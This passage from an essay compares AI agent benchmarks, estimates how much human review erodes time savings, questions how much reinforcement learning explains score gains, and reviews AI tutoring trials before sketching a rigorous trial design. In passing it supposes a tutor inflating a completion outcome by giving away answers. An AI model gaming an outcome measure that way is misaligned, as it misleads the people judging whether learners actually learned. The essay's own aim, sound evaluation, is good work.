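The kind of work probably explains the differences in scores better than task length does. About 90% of APEX-Agents tasks require a written answer, which language models are good at, while most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require someone to operate design software and look critically at the result. The evidence on length is mixed. The Remote Labor Index has the longest projects and the lowest scores, and in GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and worse as the tasks got longer. But within the Remote Labor Index, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the time the freelancer needed. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish some long ones in minutes.

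A model's performance also depends on how much context the task supplies. GDPval's instructions explain where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. APEX-Agents 1.1 hides some of this information on purpose, so a bank's preferred method, for example, might be in an old email. Bennett and colleagues found that Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, although their scores improved a lot on the tasks where they did.

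A school is closer to the second situation than the first, because no one tells a tutor in advance that a pupil missed three weeks in the autumn and confuses the denominator with the number of pieces left.

None of the tests includes contact with people, so such contact can't explain the differences between the three scores. The model gets one written brief, works alone and hands in the result. But contact with people does help explain why high scores haven't yet transformed these professions. *APEX-Agents* (2026) includes a survey of 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their time on the core activities that the test imitates. Meetings, communication, administration and learning took up much of the rest. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change such jobs as coding agents changed programming, with people delegating and checking more of the work, but they don't expect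 high scores to mean that a model can do the whole job.

Finally, the tests tolerate different amounts of error. In GDPval, a flawed report can still win if the professional's is worse, while a single missed criterion fails an APEX-Agents task. Models can also succeed in one run and fail in another. On the revised APEX-Agents, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of tasks in all four of its attempts, the highest share of any model. On some tasks, a model would find the decisive message in one run and not look for it in the next.

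The severity of failures matters as much as their number. OpenAI asked more experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers things like insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly one in 55 of all its documents would be catastrophic (0.61 × 0.03). Newer models may do better, but a school could hardly accept a tutor that seriously misled or insulted one pupil in 55.

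Somebody therefore has to check the work, and checking uses up much of the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough:

average time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × professional's time

A professional needed 404 minutes for an average task, and a review took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time. If someone reviews every output and a professional redoes the failed tasks, the average task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The model alone was 90 times as fast as the professional, but this whole process is only 1.12 times as fast. With a success rate of 85%, it would be 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make it only about 3.6 times as fast if the review still took 109 minutes. The formula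 also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

### How much of the rise comes from RL

The rise from 47.6% to 84.9% doesn't prove that RL on office tasks works. The two models come from different companies and differ in far more than their RL training, and scores can rise without any training at all. In OpenAI's experiments, having GPT-5 reason for longer added up to 6.1 points on GDPval. Better instructions, such as to check the layout by looking at images of the pages, added about 5 points to its win rate.

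The Remote Labor Index has the same problem. For its latest three models, the Center for AI Safety used stronger agent software and added a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it. It also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project instead of the usual $50, because that model costs more to run. These are sensible ways to find out what a model can do at its best, but they may account for part of the rise from the previous record of 4.2% to 15.8%.

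Developers may also have trained on tasks much like the test. Mercor sells more than 50,000 ready-made tasks written by the same network of experts that builds its benchmarks. A lab that buys several thousand of the legal tasks would probably score higher on APEX-Agents, but the score would then be a worse measure of how well its model handles a real law firm's files. Mercor doesn't publish which labs have bought which tasks.

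Testing the effect of RL itself requires comparing two copies of the same model, one with the extra training and one without, on the same unfamiliar work with the same tools. Mehta and colleagues' customer-support experiment comes close to this and found gains of 4.5 to 7.4 points on outside benchmarks. Those gains are modest compared with the rise of more than 35 points on GDPval in about a year, but one run on 1,000 tasks is also tiny compared with what the large labs do.

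### What studies of AI tutors measure

None of the three tests covers schoolteaching, and few of the AI tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded cover the whole path from diagnosis to outcome. Of the 88 studies, 87.5% evaluated the quality of the teaching and 38.6% reported a later outcome for the learner or the task. Only nine (10.2%) estimated what the learner knew or needed, used that estimate to choose what the tutor did, followed an explicit teaching strategy, and reported an outcome. For the pupil who thinks that 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12, that would mean noticing that the pupil adds the denominators, choosing an exercise for that misconception, and finding out whether the pupil stopped doing it.

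Most studies never estimated what the learner knew. Only 20 did, and 14 of those went on to use the estimate, so tutors more often lacked an estimate than ignored one.

Adak and colleagues also sorted the studies by the strongest claim about learners that each could support:

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| A component or a single reply works as intended | 12 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 |
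| The learner's next steps or task results improve | 17 |
| Real people learn more | 9 |
| The learning lasts or carries over to new material | 1 |

Of the 34 studies that reported some outcome, only ten measured human learning, and one of those met the strict test of lasting or transferable learning. In the other 24, "outcome" could mean that the learner finished the exercise, which a tutor could also achieve by giving away the answers. Adak and colleagues rightly warn against treating the 78 studies that didn't measure human learning as failures, since a paper on how to simulate students doesn't need a trial with real ones.

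Fifteen of the 88 studies trained a model specifically for tutoring, using RL or similar methods. Most of the others gave a general-purpose model instructions or extra software. The literature is therefore mainly about how well general-purpose models teach when told to, and only a small part of it helps show whether training them to teach is worth the effort.

### Trials with real pupils

The trials that do measure learning show that an AI tutor can work. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. In the first week, a randomly chosen half worked through a lesson at home with an AI tutor while the other half attended a class built around group exercises. The groups swapped in the second week. The median gain between tests before and after the lesson was more than twice as large with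 the tutor, and students typically spent less time on the lesson.

The class was a demanding comparison because it already used methods that usually beat lectures. But students with the tutor also worked alone and at their own pace, and no group did so without AI. Students took the test straight after the lesson, so the trial can't show how much they remembered at the end of the course. The tutor was GPT-4 with carefully written instructions and worked solutions for each problem. OpenAI had used RL to make GPT-4 a helpful assistant, but nobody had used RL to make this tutor teach better.

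Evidence on Google's LearnLM comes closer to answering this question. LearnLM is a version of the company's Gemini model with additional training for teaching, which Google says includes RL based on people's preferences between replies. *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a company that runs an online mathematics platform, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. When pupils got stuck, some chatted with a human tutor, and others got messages that LearnLM had drafted and a human tutor had checked. The tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with only a character or two altered.

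Pupils with LearnLM then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only a human tutor. This is the right kind of measure because the tutor can't have given away answers on a topic pupils hadn't reached. With 165 pupils, the gap of 5.5 points is very uncertain, and the researchers call the trial exploratory. A safer conclusion is that LearnLM, with a human tutor watching, did about as well as the human tutors. The trial had no group taught by ordinary Gemini, so it can't show whether the extra training helped.

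Still, the result is a useful check on simulated students. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' simulated student gained almost nothing from LearnLM 2.0 Flash. A developer relying on that simulation would have rejected a family of models that later did about as well as human tutors with real pupils. The comparison is rough, because the two studies may have used different versions of LearnLM and it had human help in the schools.

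Other results are less encouraging. Adak and colleagues cite a trial of a tutoring system called Ruffle&Riley, which learners found more engaging than reading but which gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. They also cite two 2026 studies by Philip Oreopoulos and co-authors. One found that giving pupils long-term access to Khanmigo, the tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, did not by itself lead to much real tutoring. The other found that immediate success and lasting learning don't necessarily go together. The Taipei trial, from the same year, had a more positive result, but it used RL to choose the exercises, not to change the chatbot's replies.

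RL-trained tutors have scored well with simulated students and judge models and have won some approval from teachers, but the clearest gains for real learners come from tutors that were not trained with RL to write better explanations. LearnLM falls between these two groups. These trials weren't designed to isolate the effect of RL, and nothing in them suggests that it makes a tutor worse for real pupils.

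### What a convincing trial would look like

Suppose a developer wants to show that RL has made its fractions tutor better at teaching. The trial needs three groups of pupils, assigned at random:

- one uses the RL-trained tutor
- one uses the same model without that RL, with the same instructions and tools
- one spends the same time on the school's usual exercises, with help from the teacher

Comparing the first two groups shows what RL added, and comparing the first with the third shows whether the school should want the tutor. Most published trials include only something like the second comparison, so a tutor can still do well in them if RL had no effect or made a good underlying model somewhat worse.

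The pupils take a test without the tutor when the unit ends. They take another three months later, which includes material they haven't practised. Teachers write the questions after the tutor's training has finished, and mark the answers without knowing which group each pupil was in. The developer must not use the results as a reward or to choose between versions of the tutor.

The tutor must stay the same throughout the trial, so the developer must freeze any system that keeps learning from its users. The analysis should include every pupil assigned to a group, even those who gave up after a week. Experience with Khanmigo suggests that many pupils with access to a tutor will hardly use it, and leaving them out would compare the tutor's keenest users with everyone in the ordinary class.

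The difference between the first two groups could well be small, because the underlying model may already teach decently. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,570 pupils per group, or 4,710 across the three groups. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would require about 390 per group.

The same design works for other jobs if the developer picks an outcome that matters to the client. An accounting firm could randomly assign tax returns to staff who use the RL-trained model or to staff who use the model without that training, then count how many returns from each group the tax office later corrects. A customer-service department could count how many customers come back with the same problem within a month, which is harder to fake than a satisfaction score at the end of the call. Both would have to wait for results, though a month is much shorter than a school year.

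Such trials are rare largely because they are slow and expensive. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor in two days for about $400. A trial with thousands of pupils and a test three months later would take at least a term, need the consent of schools and parents, and cost many times as much as the training.
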